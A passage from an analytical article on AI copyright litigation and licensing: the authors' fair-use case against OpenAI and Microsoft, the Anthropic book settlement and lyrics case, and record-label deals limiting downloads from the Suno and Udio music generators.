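The authors have had trouble getting market data before the judge. On 6 October Judge Stein struck out a supplementary report by their expert Michael Lasinski and barred them from relying on a market-dilution study, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). The one-paragraph order did not decide whether dilution counts as a legal harm. Chakrabarty and colleagues, whose team includes the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, say their figures on genre novels bear directly on the fair-use question, but no court appears to have accepted them as evidence so far.

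Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant, said in a filing of 23 November that print sales of 125 of the authors' books, all published before 2017, declined more slowly after ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot appeared than before. Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026) also reports that the authors' expert got the models to reproduce 437 passages word for word from 43 of the 212 books tested.

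The sales figures are weak evidence about dilution in general. A book's sales usually fall fast at first and slowly later, so the decline would have slowed as these books aged even if AI had cost them some readers. Dilution should also be weakest for print sales of older books by established authors. The figures still matter for the plaintiffs, who have to show harm to the market for their own works.

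Both sides finished their written arguments in November, but the court has not scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). A ruling may come sooner in music publishers' California case against Anthropic over song lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments on 21 October without ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by AI might be fair use, but at a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", Law360 reported in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* and *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

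Even a complete victory for authors might barely slow the supply of AI books. The AI companies would owe damages or licence fees, but the novels already on sale would remain on sale. If the companies passed on enough of the fees to add $1 to the cost of generating a novel, a book that cost $5 to make would cost $6, and two sales at $3.49 a copy would still cover it. Any gain to authors would come from the licence fees themselves. A court could in theory order a company to withdraw a model, but producers could switch to one from another company or country.

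### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

The largest payment authors have received from an AI company was over pirated copies of their books, not competing books made with AI. Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. *Training on Trial* (2026) explains that the pirated copies led to the settlement, in which Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026.

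The settlement covers roughly 480,000 books, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees. Many authors have to split that with their publisher. Anthropic faced damages of up to $150,000 a work at trial, a theoretical maximum of $72 billion, which helps explain why it settled after the court ruled in its favor on training.

The payment is the same for a romance novel that competes with AI books as for an old academic monograph that doesn't. It also didn't go to most of the people AI books hurt the most. A book qualified only if it was in the pirated collections that Anthropic downloaded in 2021 and 2022 and its owner had registered the copyright in time. Many self-published authors never register, and nobody who published a first novel in 2023 could qualify.

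The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and gave it no licence for future training. Authors kept the right to sue over what its models produce, but the terms don't limit how many novels people can write with Claude. An author who received $1,500 got the equivalent of royalties on about 430 ebooks, at $3.49 in royalties each, but it was a single payment for past copying.

### Licensed music generators

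Record companies have negotiated limits on how AI-made songs are distributed. The three largest sued the music generators Suno and Udio in 2024. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a new version of the service for 2026. Udio almost immediately stopped letting users download their songs, apart from a short period for saving old ones, so that new tracks would stay on its platform. Warner Music settled with both companies the following month. Under its deal with Suno, free users would be able to play and share songs made with the new licensed models but not download them, and paying users would have a monthly download limit.

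A song that can't leave Udio can't collect royalties on Spotify or appear on a band's official page, so streaming services don't have to detect it. But people can record a song as it plays, or use another generator, including free ones that run on their own computers.

A download limit is a weaker measure because it must be very low to deter fraud. If a $10 subscription allowed 500 downloads a month, each song would cost 2 cents, far less than Michael Smith paid for his. One of his songs earned about $6 a month, so even a charge of $1 a download would not have stopped him.

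The number of AI tracks has not fallen since the deals. Deezer's daily total rose by half between January and June 2026, after Udio had blocked downloads. The total might have risen more without the block, but that can't be checked from Deezer's totals, which don't show which generator made each track. The deals could also have little visible effect because Suno, the more popular generator, still lets paying users download their tracks.

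Nobody has published what musicians earn from the licences either. The record companies said artists could choose whether to take part and would be paid if they did, but kept the sums private. The deals may also help the record companies in court. Chhabria had rejected a claim for lost licence fees as circular, because any copyright owner could demand a fee for the disputed use and then count the unpaid fee as a harm. The record industry's trade group argues, in the RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), that this objection no longer applies now that companies are paying for music to train on.
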